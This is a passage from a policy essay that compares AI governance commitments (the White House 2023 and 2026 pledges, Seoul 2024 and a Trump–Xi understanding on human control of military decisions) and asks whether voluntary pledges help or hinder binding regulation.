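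How much the understanding requires would depend on those definitions. Under Bessent's narrower wording, quoted by The Straits Times, no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A general could comply with that by ordering an attack and then letting machines choose every target. Bessent's broader wording, "any military decisions", would rule out many air-defence systems that have to react within seconds.

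The narrow version would require almost nothing of either government, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a war. The broad version would conflict with what both armed forces are trying to do. Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. In the United States, Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

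Neither government could easily check whether the other was complying, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it with one click. If one side discovered a violation, it could abandon the understanding too, but it would struggle to show that the other had broken a promise because the two had never agreed on its wording.

A better precedent comes from November 2024, when Xi met President Biden in Lima. In their published accounts of the meeting, both governments reported the leaders' view that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said this about their own weapons in 2022, so the main change was that China now said it too. The statement provided for no inspections or penalties and probably altered nobody's plans. But it concerned one identifiable decision,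 and both sides put it in writing.

The two governments could extend that statement one decision at a time, for example to strikes on another nuclear power's territory. They could also agree to keep a record of who approved each such strike, which they could show the other side after an accident. Putin was in Shenzhen too, but Bessent mentioned only Trump and Xi as parties to the understanding. An extended statement should include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and is fighting a war.

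### The four commitments compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about the promises as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Shenzhen 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Mostly not | Yes on publishing, no on thresholds | Partly, since the steps have dates but no standards | No |
| More than they would do anyway? | Little for the leaders | Yes on paper, less as companies revise their frameworks | Probably, for most signatories | No if narrow, yes if broad |
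| Can others check it? | Only what companies publish | Yes for publication, rarely for conduct | Not unless auditors publish | Hardly |
| Does a breach cost anything? | Reputation | Small fines in California, otherwise mainly reputation | Reputation, and legal risk for false claims | Loss of the other side's restraint |
| Does it cover those who matter? | Most leading American developers, but no Chinese ones | Broadest, but without DeepSeek and Alibaba | Most leading American developers | The two main powers, without Russia |

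None of the four would hold back a party that saw a large advantage in racing. Only the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company can't control involves holding back development at all. The September statements about pacing would do worse than the Accord on the first question, because they contained no speed or date.

### Whether soft pledges help or hinder

Defenders of voluntary pledges say that the pledges establish norms, teach companies useful habits and make legislation easier. The four cases give this view some support. The Seoul text repeats all eight of the 2023 promises and adds the safety frameworks. California then required such frameworks by law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires them. Legislators could refer to existing frameworks, and companies could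 hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

The pledges probably influenced the content of these laws more than their existence. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first White House commitments.

International controls on hazardous chemicals are a clearer example of a voluntary pledge becoming law. From 1989 governments could join a voluntary scheme under which an exporter of certain banned or restricted chemicals needed the importing country's consent. In 1998, after nearly a decade of learning how to run the procedure, they made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention.

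Evidence for good habits is harder to interpret. Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have improved their conduct, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

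Critics answer that pledges let companies look responsible while delaying binding rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create an illusion of action. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later Amodei was still asking Congress for a law. The Western Journal, which is sympathetic to Trump, introduced the Accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". This is evidence of how supporters present the Accord, but it doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have passed anything.

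Critics have better evidence from the chemical industry. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Because the programme expelled nobody for poor performance, it could attract companies that wanted its good reputation without paying to improve.

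Companies that forestall a law with a voluntary pledge can leave the public better off. Suppose a law would reduce harm by 10 units, but the burden on the public of campaigning for it would offset 4 of them, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily reduce harm by 7, the public gains more than it would from the law, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. But if they carry out only 53 percent of what they promise, the average score in Wang and colleagues' study, the public gains just 3.7 and would have chosen the law had it known. A pledge is therefore a reasonable alternative to regulation only if outsiders can see how well companies are keeping it.

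Companies also need a reason to offer the 7 units, and the threat of regulation can provide one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models this argument formally and compares it with data on toxic emissions in American states. Companies reduced emissions more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. If that also holds for AI, a government that rules out legislation weakens the pledges it is relying on. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd, so companies may not see much of a threat.

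California's law punishes developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves, so their safest response is to promise less or to write "may" instead of "will". Legislators can prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain.

On this evidence, non-binding pledges are worth having if they come with dates, public evidence and a credible threat of legislation. The Accord now has dates. Congress could create the threat by drafting a bill that requires the same four layers of control and sets minimum standards for them, then voting on it if the auditors' findings are not public by the spring of 2027. Companies that had kept their pledges would have to do little more to comply.
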